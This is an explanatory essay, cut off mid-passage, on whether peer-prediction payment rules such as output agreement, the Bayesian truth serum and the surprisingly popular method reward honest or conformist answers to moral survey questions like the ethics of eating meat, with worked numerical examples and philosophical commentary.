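# Peer prediction on moral questions: does paying for agreement reward conformity over considered judgment?

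## Paying for answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay people according to how their answers relate statistically to other people's answers. Economists and computer scientists devised these rules for questions where the organiser has no answer key, such as whether a film is good or whether a survey respondent has ever padded her tax deductions. Under a suitable rule, and given fairly strong assumptions about what the participants believe, each participant expects to earn the most by answering honestly as long as the others do too. It is less clear how well this works on real people. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such rules and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak.

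Moral questions have no answer key either, which makes them candidates for this kind of scoring. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 8,937 American adults whether eating meat is wrong. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 4% called it morally wrong, 41% called it morally acceptable and 54% said it is not a moral issue. Suppose Pew had paid each respondent according to how her answer related to everyone else's. The money might have drawn out what she really thinks about meat, but it might also have taught her to give the most common answer.

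### Questions that never resolve

It is easy to pay for a rain forecast based on its accuracy, because the next day's weather shows whether it rained. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster her highest expected score when she reports the probability she actually believes. Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and the organiser pays her, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Reporting 70% earns her 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = $0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns her $0.70, so she does better by exaggerating. Suppose instead that the organiser pays one dollar minus the square of her error, where the error is the difference between her stated probability and 1 if it rains, or 0 if it stays dry. Reporting 70% then earns 1 − (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = $0.79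 on average, which is more than the $0.70 she would earn by reporting 100% and the most she can earn with any report.

Lehmann recommends such rules over any comparison with peers when the truth will become known, because the forecaster's best report then does not depend on what other people do. Even a small chance of checking is enough. For example, an organiser can elicit honest forecasts of whether ten published studies would replicate if somebody may rerun one of them.

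Many questions have answers that cannot be checked against an outcome. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave peer prediction its name, lists several reasons: an objective outcome may not exist, it may stay private, or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone now. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) adds questions about the effects of policies. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died under a mask mandate that the government never imposed.

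A forecast of what people would think about eating meat after careful reflection resembles the mask mandate case, because most people never go through the reflection. An organiser could have a sample of people read about and discuss the question, then count their opinions, and a forecast of that count could be checked like a weather forecast. But the count would show what these people thought after this particular reading, which may differ from what they would think after hearing the best arguments on all sides. There is no date on which we find out whether eating meat is in fact wrong. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) presents rules for cases where the truth is hard to reach or does not exist, and philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions fits a moral question.

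### Why not simply ask?

Pollsters do simply ask, and economists distrust the answers for two reasons.

One problem is effort. Forming an opinion takes time, and the benefit of a well-formed opinion goes to whoever commissioned the survey. A person who fills in online questionnaires for a flat fee earns the most per hour by clicking fast. Lehmann argues that a purely self-interested respondent will not bother to get information if doing so takes any time or effort and nobody rewards her for it.

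People may also answer to please others. Miller and colleagues observe that people who rate products and sellers may want to be nice, fear retaliation, or care how their ratings make them look. Moral questions seem especially exposed to this pressure, since a moral opinion reflects on the person who voices it and usually doesn't require her to give anything up. The pressure can favour either answer, so the same person might say "fine" at a barbecue and "wrong" in front of an ethics lecturer. Lehmann recounts an experiment in which people facing a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to part with the money gave 44%. The obvious explanation is that people wanted to look generous, though some of the gap may come from carelessness with hypothetical money.

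People often tell the truth without being paid for it, and a badly chosen payment can make them less truthful. Lehmann also describes an experiment in which participants on a fixed fee reported more truthfully than participants under a peer-prediction rule, who quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Telling the truth took no effort in that experiment, though, which favored the fixed fee.

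### Using a peer in place of the answer key

Peer prediction is based on the idea that a person's own impression helps predict other people's impressions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with buyers who rate a product, and most of the vocabulary comes from their example.

The product is either good or bad. Nobody observes its quality directly, but it affects every buyer's experience. Quality is therefore the latent state, the unobserved fact or common cause that makes different people's impressions correlated. Each buyer has one experience, satisfying or disappointing, and that is her signal, the private impression she has before she decides what to report. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. All buyers know these figures, and before trying the product they all think good and bad equally likely. The assumption that people start from the same probabilities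 and differ only in their signals is called the common prior.

Overall, 35% of experiences are disappointing, but only 15% of experiences with a good product are, so a disappointed buyer lowers her probability that the product is good from 50% to 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.35, or about 21%. She therefore expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 54%. By the same calculation, a satisfied buyer arrives at 71%. A peer-based payment depends entirely on this gap, because if both kinds of buyer expected the same thing of the next one, comparing reports could not separate an honest buyer from a dishonest one.

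With these numbers, even the disappointed buyer thinks the next person will probably be satisfied. If the organiser pays her simply for matching that person, she will hide her disappointment. Kong and Schoenebeck list getting the truth from people who believe they are in the minority as one of the field's two main challenges, and the more elaborate payment rules exist largely to deal with it. On the question of meat, Pew's 4% are the people who need such protection.

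Carrying the vocabulary over to meat takes some care. The signal is the judgment a person finds she has when someone puts the question to her. The latent state is whatever makes her judgment and her neighbour's go together, and that could be a moral fact they both partly grasp or a childhood of the same dinners. The mathematics is identical in the two cases. The common prior looks shakier still. Imagine two people who both think eating meat is wrong, one living among vegetarians and the other in ranching country. They have the same signal, so a common prior implies that they make the same guess about how many others agree with them, and they plainly would not. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, concede the point about surveys in general. Predictions from like-minded respondents vary considerably, and they doubt that a prior belief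 untouched by one's own opinion has much psychological reality. (The Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's invention, asks each person for an answer and for a forecast of everyone's answers, and rewards answers that turn out more common than people forecast.)

The last term, equilibrium, means a situation in which nobody can expect to earn more by changing her own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Karger and colleagues give a simple case. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a large prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all write down 0 without thinking, run a quick search and write 100 million, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed her figure alone would lose the prize, and the prize is no larger for the careful estimate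 than for the others.

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only her own strategy. An equilibrium is truthful if everyone reports her own signal and uninformative if everyone ignores it. For example, if three people win a prize for agreeing about whether eating meat is wrong, they could all answer "not wrong" without thinking about the question, and none of them would gain by changing her answer.

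### Four answers to one question

When an organiser pays for an answer to a moral question, there are at least four things the money might reward.

- The conventional answer is the one that people know to be the accepted one in their society, whether or not they share it.
- The honest answer reports the view a person holds now.
- The considered judgment is the view she would hold after informed and careful reflection.
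- The correct answer is the true one, supposing that moral questions have true answers.

On a moral question, the common answer, a person's frank answer, her considered answer and the correct answer can all differ. A student might know that nearly everyone around her thinks eating meat is fine, but feel uneasy enough about it to call it wrong if she answers frankly. After a term of reading, she might conclude that factory farming is wrong but hunting is not, and she could still be mistaken.

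The conventional answer on eating meat in the United States is clear. Pew asked people what they themselves believe, not what their society accepts, but the split is so lopsided that we can fairly safely infer the second from the first. But Evans and Corichi report that 47% of Americans call having an abortion morally wrong, 21% call it acceptable and 31% see no moral issue, so the country as a whole has no conventional answer on abortion. Its subgroups may well have their own, since 78% of White evangelical Protestants call abortion wrong, compared with 11% of atheists. The conventional answer can therefore depend on whom the organiser picks as peers.

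Honest answers to a moral question can also change once people think about it. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had students in three large philosophy classes read an argument for vegetarianism and discuss it for 50 minutes. Agreement that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical rose from 37% before the instruction to 54% a few days afterwards. In an earlier experiment, 43% of students who had studied meat ethics agreed, compared with 29% of those who had studied charitable giving. The reading argued only one side, so the 54% figure does not measure considered judgment, and some students may have written what they thought their teachers hoped for. Their purchases suggest that a wish to please teachers does not fully explain the change. Among the 113 students whose campus food receipts the researchers could obtain,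 the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it held steady in a comparison group. A payment rule that drew perfectly honest answers from these classes at the start of term would have recorded about 37% agreement.

Writers on peer prediction sometimes treat an honest answer and a considered judgment as the same thing. Weaver and Prelec call an answer truthful "in the dual sense of honest and carefully considered". This does little harm in their main experiments, which asked people whether they recognised each of 72 names and terms, a third of which did not exist. Considering such an item carefully means pausing to check one's memory. People who stood to earn money from their truth-serum scores took more care, spending 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire where others spent 6 minutes 28 seconds. The extra 55 seconds over 72 items are a gain in attention, but reflecting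 on a moral question such as the ethics of eating meat presumably takes longer.

The theorems behind the payment rules concern only honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck define truth-telling as reporting one's private signal unaltered, and they call a rule truthful if this strategy gives a person her highest expected payment when everyone else follows it too. The signal need not be thoughtful or have any connection with what is right. If a person's first impression about meat is a prejudice, a truthful rule pays her to report the prejudice. Even where every assumption holds, the theorems leave open whether the payment gives her a reason to reflect, draws her towards convention, or brings the collected reports any closer to a correct answer.

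In *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to experiments published in *Nature* on treating surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true. He saw a large advantage in the organiser never needing to learn the truth, and he listed the morality of abortion among the topics the method could be applied to, along with the existence of God and the location of space aliens. But he did not expect it to uncover moral truth. He thought the method works only where finding the truth is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. He predicted that people would come to use it widely to produce "standard safe answers", which anyone can repeat with less fear of seeming strange or ignorant. He thought those who want true answers even when the truth is unpopular would need something closer to prediction markets. Such markets are hard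 to use for moral questions about meat or abortion, since they have to pay out on an outcome.

Hanson based his forecast on incentives and offered no data. One of his readers objected that the majority's answer need not be *surprisingly* common, and that a minority answer could easily be more common than people expect because the majority hardly considers it. Pew found that 4% of Americans call eating meat wrong, but it did not ask respondents to guess that figure. If their average guess had been 2%, the dissenters' answer would have been surprisingly common and the truth serum would have rewarded it. If they had guessed 10%, the same answer would have scored badly.

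## From paying for a match to paying for surprisingly common answers

### Output agreement

The simplest peer-based rule, which economists call output agreement, pays a person if her report matches that of a randomly chosen peer. According to Lehmann, the computer scientists von Ahn and Dabbish were the first to propose and use it, in a 2004 computer game. Two strangers saw the same picture, typed labels for it and scored when their labels matched. The game cheaply collected labels useful for building image-recognition software. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one lynx from another.

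Witkowski (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction*, gives an example similar to the disappointed buyer's, but with hotel guests. Before anyone checks in, the hotel has a 30% chance of being good. A good hotel gives 60% of its guests a great stay, and a bad one gives 10%. After a great stay, a guest raises her probability that the hotel is good to 72%. She then puts the chance that another guest also had a great stay at 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.10, or 46%. If the organiser pays $2 for a match, she expects $0.92 for reporting honestly and $1.08 for reporting a poor stay, so she reports a poor stay. Guests who had a poor stay put the chance that another guest had a great one at only 18%, so they have no reason to lie. If all guests give the report they expect to pay most, they all report a poor stay and the organiser learns nothing about the hotel.

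Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, state that output agreement rewards honesty exactly when each person thinks her own answer is the single most likely answer for her peer, even if it isn't a majority answer. Suppose a respondent knows how Pew's answers on abortion split and can earn $2 by matching a random American. Answering "wrong", the choice of 47%, would earn her $0.94 on average, compared with $0.62 for "not a moral issue" and $0.42 for "acceptable". More than half of the country would therefore have a reason to report a view they don't hold.

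An exception arises because many people overestimate how widely others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A vegetarian who wrongly believes that most people agree with her about meat will answer honestly under output agreement, because she thinks she belongs to the largest group. She will usually lose money by doing so.

Lehmann cites a result by Waggoner and Chen that the most such a rule can bring out is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. On a moral question, that is usually the conventional answer. The philosopher Philipp Schoenegger objects to matching rules for this reason. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021), he looks for a way to pay participants in surveys about moral responsibility, knowledge and free will. Researchers have no agreed answers to these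 questions, so they cannot pay for correct ones. If they paid for common answers, he argues, participants might just guess what most people would say.

### Scoring a forecast

Miller and colleagues kept the comparison with a peer but stopped paying for the match. Their organiser treats each report as a forecast of what the peer will report, and scores the forecast. In the hotel example it works like this:

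1. Before collecting any reports, the organiser works out what each kind of guest would expect. A guest with a great stay gives a 46% chance that her peer had one too, and a guest with a poor stay gives an 18% chance.
2. The guest reports only "great" or "poor".
3. The organiser looks up the forecast that belongs to her report and scores it against what the peer reported, using a proper scoring rule.

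One such scoring rule is the logarithmic one. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report. It is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better. (The organiser can add a constant so that nobody ends up owing money.)

If the guest with the great stay reports "great", the organiser credits her with a 46% forecast, and her average score is 0.46 × ln 0.46 + 0.54 × ln 0.54 = −0.69. If she reports "poor", the organiser credits her with an 18% forecast, which she thinks is too low, and her average score is 0.46 × ln 0.18 + 0.54 × ln 0.82 = −0.90. She now does better by telling the truth, even though she still thinks most guests had a poor stay. The guest with the poor stay also does better by being honest, averaging −0.47 instead of −0.65.

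This scoring rule is far from paying for agreement. A guest who reports "great" scores −0.78 if her peer also reports "great" and −0.62 if her peer reports "poor", so she earns slightly more when they disagree. The worst score, −1.71, goes to a guest who reports "poor" when her peer reports "great". A guest who dishonestly reports "poor" risks that score because her report implies an 82% chance that her peer will also report "poor", when she thinks the chance is only 54%.

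Schoenegger says that this method still favours the consensus answer to some extent. He is right in the sense that guests with the more common experience earn more on average (−0.47) than guests with the rarer one (−0.69). But if her peer is honest, a guest with the rarer experience who reports the common one instead lowers her average from −0.69 to −0.90. If the peer always says "poor", then "poor" is the best reply for everyone, a weakness this method shares with output agreement.

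The organiser can also outweigh other motives by multiplying all the scores by the same number, which doesn't change which report is best but widens the gap between honesty and lying. Miller and colleagues suggest using this against conflicts of interest, such as a restaurant owner's friends wanting to leave a kind review. It should work for embarrassment too. Suppose a moral dissenter with the beliefs of our happy hotel guest would give up $5 to avoid admitting her view. Honesty is worth 0.21 points more to her than lying, so the organiser has to pay a little over $24 per point. At $25 per point, the best and worst possible payments are about $38 apart, which is a lot for one survey question.

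#### What the organiser has to know

To calculate the figures of 46% and 18%, the organiser needs the starting probability that the hotel is good and the share of great stays at each kind of hotel. The guests must accept the same inputs. Witkowski says the crucial requirement is that the organiser can work out a guest's belief from their report.

Miller and colleagues propose to estimate the figures from past ratings. A website with a long history can count how many of its products ended up with about 10% favourable ratings, how many with about 20%, and so on up to 90%. These counts give the starting probabilities for the next product. The organiser updates them after each new rating using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. In one of their examples, the probability of a favourable rating is 50% at first, rises to 59% after one favourable report, and falls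 back to 50% if the next is unfavourable.

It is hard to see what history an organiser could use for a question about eating meat. Polls on earlier moral questions, such as gambling and divorce, are little help in estimating how a person who objects to eating meat expects her neighbours to answer.

Miller and colleagues also consider people who have private information beyond their own impression. A reviewer on a grant panel might recognise the other reviewers' names and realise that 70% of them are economists, which the organiser doesn't know. She may then distort her report so that the organiser credits her with a forecast closer to her real one. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report such background beliefs too, preferably before they see the product, because their impression of it may colour those beliefs. That timing would work for a new film, but adults who answer a question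 about meat have usually had their impression for years.

In the hotel example, the forecasts of 46% and 18% set a cutoff of about 31%. A guest who puts the chance of a "great" report from her peer above that can expect to earn more by reporting "great", and one who puts it lower can expect to earn more by reporting "poor". Under output agreement, the cutoff is 50%. The guest with the great stay puts the chance at 46%, so she lies under output agreement and tells the truth under the method of Miller and colleagues. But if she expected only 25% of guests to agree with her, perhaps because she knows the clientele is hard to please, reporting "poor" would pay better under both rules.

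Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every rule that collects only an answer has cutoffs of this kind, which become boundaries between regions when there are three or more possible answers. The best-paid answer depends only on what a person expects her peer to say. If a vegetarian and a meat-eater both expect 10% of their peers to say eating meat is wrong, the same answer pays best for both, even though it is a lie for one of them. Every such rule therefore needs an assumption about what people with each view expect their peers to say. Frongillo and Witkowski think the original method assumes too much shared knowledge to be practical.

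### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets around the organiser's ignorance by asking each person for a forecast of everyone's answers along with her own. Each of the two earns her a score. The one for her answer is the information score:

information score = ln (actual share of the answer ÷ geometric mean of the forecasts of that share)

The geometric mean of two forecasts is the square root of their product, so forecasts of 10% and 40% have a geometric mean of 20%, while their ordinary average is 25%. If 20% of people call eating meat wrong and the geometric mean forecast was 10%, each of those people scores ln 2, or +0.69. If the mean forecast was 40%, they each score −0.69. The score is zero when the mean forecast equals the actual percentage.

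The other score rewards accurate forecasting. For each possible answer, the organiser multiplies its actual share by the logarithm of the person's forecast divided by that share, and then adds up the results:

forecast score = sum of [actual share × ln (her forecast ÷ actual share)]

A perfect forecast scores zero and every other forecast scores less. If the true split is 20% to 80%, someone who forecast 10% to 90% gets −0.04 and someone who forecast an even split gets −0.19. This gives people a reason to report their real expectations, which the organiser needs to calculate the information score. If the two scores carry equal weight, all participants' points add up to zero, so one group can gain points only if others lose them.

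#### Why a person expects others to underestimate her view

The rule relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner, someone who revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, treats her own view as evidence of how common that view is. The guest with the great stay estimates that 46% of guests had one. She also knows that guests with a poor stay estimate 18%. So she expects the average forecast to be 0.46 × 46% + 0.54 × 18%, or about 31%. This is below her own estimate of 46%, so she expects people to underestimate the number of great stays.

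The guest with the poor stay reasons in the same way. She thinks 82% of stays were poor and expects the average forecast to be about 77%. Both guests expect their own experience to be surprisingly common. They can't both be right, but each must report before she finds out, and what she believes at that point is enough to make honesty her best choice.

Bayes' rule shows why the popularity of a view drops out of the information score. Suppose the world could be in one of several states, each with its own share of dissenters. The share in a given state equals the overall probability of dissent multiplied by how much more likely that state becomes once we learn that someone dissents. Another person's forecast of dissent equals the same overall probability multiplied by how much more likely that person's own view becomes once we learn that someone else dissents. The information score divides the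 share by the forecasts, so the overall probability of dissent cancels. The remaining ratio measures how well the reported view fits the state of the world, compared with how well it fits other people's views. On average, a person does best on this measure by reporting her actual view.

Prelec could therefore say that his rule "removes all bias in favor of consensus". Honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority. This improves substantially on output agreement, and the organiser no longer needs to know any probabilities beforehand. Schoenegger recommends the truth serum for most research in experimental philosophy for these reasons.

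This guarantee applies to a person's expected earnings, not her actual earnings, and assumes that her own view is her only private information. It also requires that she and the others share a common prior, which is doubtful for moral questions, and that the others answer honestly. Here too, people can coordinate on false answers and earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

Lehmann points out that the organiser needs many respondents to compare forecasts with the actual distribution of answers. If a reviewer predicts that 1 in 16 colleagues will recommend a paper, the organiser needs at least 16 reports to test her prediction, whereas the method of Miller and colleagues works with three people. Later versions of the truth serum work with two or three, but they are usually more complicated.

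### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

We can use the comparison between answers and forecasts to choose which answer to believe, as well as to decide who gets paid. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed selecting the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people in their study said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state. These people expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they could guess how someone who had never heard of Harrisburg would answer. The average forecast for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower, which made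 "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Asking people how sure they are does not solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions. On both, two thirds of people say yes and are 67% confident, while one third say no and are 83% confident. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, because people started with different background beliefs about the two. No formula that uses only votes and confidence can distinguish the two questions. Adding people's forecasts of how others will vote makes this possible, because they expect more than two thirds to say yes on one question and fewer on the other.

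The general argument assumes two possible worlds, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. People vote on the evidence they have. Evidence for yes turns up more often in the world where yes is true, so more people vote yes there. Nobody is certain which world they are in, so each person's forecast of the yes vote falls between its shares in the two worlds. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% say yes given that it isn't. Forecasts of the yes vote will then fall between 60% and 90%, while the actual share will be 60%, so "no" will be more common than forecast even though it loses the vote.

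Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 either-or questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked people how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, people mostly forecast a fairly even split, and the rule rarely overturns a majority when forecasts are like that.

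In the art study, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a shared bias. Both gallery professionals and students knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. Shown a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

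These studies tested whether forecasts help to pick the right answer from a set of votes, so they provide little evidence about the truth serum as a payment. The researchers paid flat fees in some studies and added bonuses for accuracy in others, but they did not base pay on truth-serum scores.

The rule has had less success predicting future events. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies, with methods fixed in advance, and found the rule only slightly better than other ways of pooling opinions. An earlier test on American football games at first looked encouraging for people who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable. Lee, Danileiko and Vi then reported a coding error in that analysis in their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method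 to Predict NFL Games"*. Lehmann notes that the corrected forecasts were slightly worse than those of media experts, whereas the original paper had reported them as slightly better.

All of these questions have a correct answer, and the proof by Prelec and colleagues requires one. To apply the proof to eating meat, we would have to assume that more people call it wrong in a world where it is wrong than in a world where it isn't. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly wrong. He thinks his method helps where some people know more than others and also know that the others lack their information. A trained dermatologist may be in this position, and so may a vegetarian. But the vegetarian's ability to predict what meat-eaters will say doesn't show that she knows more than they do, because members of a tiny sect can also usually predict that outsiders will disagree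 with them.

### A worked example with 20% dissenters

Take a country where 20% of people think eating meat is wrong. I'll call them dissenters here only because they are outnumbered.

Suppose nobody knows the 20% figure, but everyone starts with the same rough idea of how common the view might be and adjusts it based on their own opinion. The scores then depend heavily on that initial idea.

Suppose first that people thought 5% and 20% equally likely. A dissenter takes her own opinion as a sign that dissent is fairly common, so her probability for the 20% figure rises to 80% and she forecasts 17% dissent. Everyone else lowers that probability slightly and forecasts about 12%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 12.7%, so dissent scores ln (20 ÷ 12.7), or +0.45.

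Now suppose that people thought 20% and 50% equally likely, perhaps because newspapers had run many stories about the rise of vegetarianism. Dissenters forecast 41% and everyone else forecasts 32%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 33.3%, so the dissenters' answer, still given by 20% of people, now scores ln (20 ÷ 33.3), or −0.51.

| | People thought 5% or 20% equally likely | People thought 20% or 50% equally likely |
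|---|---|---|
| Dissenters' forecast of dissent | 17% | 41% |
| Other people's forecast of dissent | 12% | 32% |
| Geometric mean of all forecasts | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual share of dissenters | 20% | 20% |
| Score for dissent | +0.45 | −0.51 |
| Score for the majority answer | −0.08 | +0.19 |

The surprisingly popular rule would also switch its answer, from "wrong" where people had expected 5% or 20% to "not wrong" where they had expected 20% or 50%.

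The loss of 0.51 is consistent with Prelec's theorem. A dissenter who knows only what everyone knows, plus her own opinion, thinks there is a 71% chance that half the country agrees with her. If half does agree, dissent scores +0.32 and the majority answer −0.24. Weighing this against the possibility that the share is lower, she expects +0.09 from answering honestly and −0.12 from conforming. She answers honestly and loses money because the true share is the lower one.

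But suppose she is a campaigner who has seen an unpublished poll and knows that the true share is 20%, while everyone else still wavers between 20% and 50%. She can work out that dissent will score −0.51 and the majority answer +0.19. If she cares only about the money, she will say that eating meat is fine. The theorem doesn't guarantee that honesty is her best strategy here, because she has private information besides her own opinion. This may be fairly common on moral questions, since people who hold an unpopular view often have a good idea of how unpopular it is.

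Publishing the poll would remove both the campaigner's advantage and the reward for honesty. If everyone knew the figure and forecast 20%, both answers would score zero.

These calculations don't depend on the reasons for or against eating meat. If the 20% believed instead that parents may beat their children, they would earn the same +0.45 among people who had expected 5% or 20%. People with an excellent argument against eating meat would still lose 0.51 each in a group that had expected more people to share their view.

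## What moral answers are supposed to have in common

Peer-based payment relies on two assumptions: a latent state makes people's answers correlated, and those people share a common prior. Both are easy to picture when people rate a hotel, because it has some actual quality that all its guests experience. It is harder to say what people share when they judge an act wrong.

### Three explanations for one correlation

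Suppose a researcher asks the people of a small country whether it is permissible to break a promise to someone who has since died. Nobody has ever run a poll on this. People know only that the country leans heavily one way, so that either 90% or 10% of them find it permissible, and before consulting their own feelings they think the two possibilities equally likely. The country might lean heavily for any of these reasons:

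- There is a moral fact about promises to the dead, and 90% of people see it correctly.
- Everyone would reach the same conclusion after enough thought, and 90% of first impressions already agree with it.
- Everyone grew up on the same folk tales, and 90% of them took away the same lesson.

A woman who finds it permissible now thinks there is a 90% chance that most of the country agrees with her, so she puts the chance that the next person will agree at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Someone who finds it wrong puts the chance that the next person will call it permissible at 18%. Under the logarithmic score that Miller and colleagues use, each of them expects to average −0.47 for honesty and −1.44 for lying.

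These figures are the same whether answers correlate because of moral insight, a shared tendency to converge or folk tales. The payment formula uses only reports and forecasts, not the reason they correlate. The truth serum's theorem doesn't require the question to have a correct answer. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related payment rule, gives the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. The theory treats each person's taste as a private coin toss and assumes that all participants know how such tosses are distributed.

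Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, assume that one true model generates everybody's signals, even if people have mistaken beliefs about that model. They say a person's signal is correct by definition because it comes from the true model. This is harmless when the signal is a buyer's experience of a digital camera, since she was disappointed if she felt disappointed. But on a moral question, it guarantees only that a person holds her view, not that the view is right.

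A researcher would need evidence from outside the payment scheme to choose between the explanations. She could ask the same questions in a country with different folk tales, or give people a month to think and see whether their answers become more similar. Even both tests might not settle the matter, because people everywhere could share a bias that survives reflection.

### Swapping the labels

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that if the organiser doesn't know what probabilities people start from, no payment rule can guarantee that people earn strictly more by all answering honestly than by all swapping the labels, saying "wrong" when they mean "permissible" and vice versa.

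The proof compares situations that the organiser cannot tell apart. In one hypothetical country, most people find the act permissible and everyone answers honestly. In its mirror image, most people find the act wrong, their starting probabilities are reversed too, and everyone says the opposite of what she thinks. The organiser receives the same answers from both countries, and the participants in both expect the same answers from each other. So if nobody can gain by deviating in one country, nobody can in the other.

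Suppose that in the first country some rule paid more for honesty than for swapping. In the mirror country the two payments trade places, so the same rule would pay more for swapping.

An organiser can at best make honesty pay as much as any relabelling of the answers, and Kong and Schoenebeck design a rule that does this. It rewards each person for agreement but makes the group's total payment depend on disagreement. If people conspire to give the same answer, each of them gains by going along, but the total shrinks. Honesty therefore pays strictly more than any equilibrium, other than a relabelling, in which everyone follows the same strategy, provided that no two signals are the same signal under different names.

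Nobody expects a whole country to say "permissible" when they mean "wrong" and vice versa. Kong and Schoenebeck call such arrangements unnatural and risky because they take extreme coordination. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, finds the same swapped equilibrium in his own method. He dismisses it on similar grounds, arguing that the true answer is the first one that comes to mind and that people know this holds for others too.

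For moral questions, the idea behind the proof matters more than the swap itself. Two situations that produce the same reports and expectations must produce the same payments, which is why the payments can't distinguish the three explanations of the promise case. A subtler change of meaning could go unnoticed in the same way. If everyone takes "wrong" to mean "frowned upon around here", the organiser may be paying for honest answers about local disapproval.

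An organiser who knew people's starting probabilities could detect a swap. Miller and colleagues would estimate these probabilities from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that either people gave those ratings honestly without a special payment rule, and the rule is unnecessary, or they didn't, and the ratings are unreliable.

### What philosophers could take the payment to measure

Philosophers disagree about what a moral judgment is, so they would also disagree about what these payments measure.

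A moral realist thinks some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. She can treat people's answers as unreliable readings of one fact, like a patient's temperature taken with twenty different thermometers. She will worry that the answers share an error, as readings from thermometers made in one factory can. If a popular ghost story has led 90% of the country to the wrong answer about promises to the dead, their answers correlate as strongly as if they had all recognized the truth.

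Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever people would accept under suitable conditions, such as full information and impartial reasoning. A constructivist can value paying for agreement to the extent that people's first impressions match what they would accept under those conditions, but needs some other reason to think that they do match.

An expressivist holds that someone who calls an act wrong is voicing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing the act. Asking about promises to the dead is then a little like asking about wine. An honest answer reveals the attitude, and the truth serum rewards that answer if it is surprisingly common. Upbringing is a good source of correlation on this view, because an attitude learned from folk tales is still the person's own. The expressivist can still criticise some attitudes as ignorant or confused, but the payment doesn't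 help her do so.

### Do moral judgments behave like beliefs?

Realists treat moral judgments as beliefs, and psychologists can test part of this view. Beliefs come in degrees, which should roughly follow the rules of probability. Moral Bayesianism is the claim that confidence in moral judgments follows these rules too. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril tested this claim in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, using three experiments with participants recruited in Israel.

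The philosopher Michael Smith distinguishes between how sure someone is that an act is wrong and how wrong she thinks it is. Many people are equally sure that killing an innocent person and lying to a friend for personal gain are both wrong, but they think the killing is far worse. Only confidence should behave like a probability.

The experiments checked one rule of probability, finite additivity. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So if a host will serve either tea or coffee, but not both, a guest who thinks tea is 70% likely should think coffee is 30% likely. Desires needn't work like this, since the guest might want both drinks very much.

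In the first experiment, 389 people used a slider from "not at all" to "very much" to answer questions about 76 dilemmas, such as whether to travel to India or South America. Some questions asked what they believed would happen and others what they wanted. Each person rated only one of the two options in a dilemma, and the researchers added the two options' average ratings together. These sums were closer to 100 for beliefs than for desires, which gave the researchers two benchmarks.

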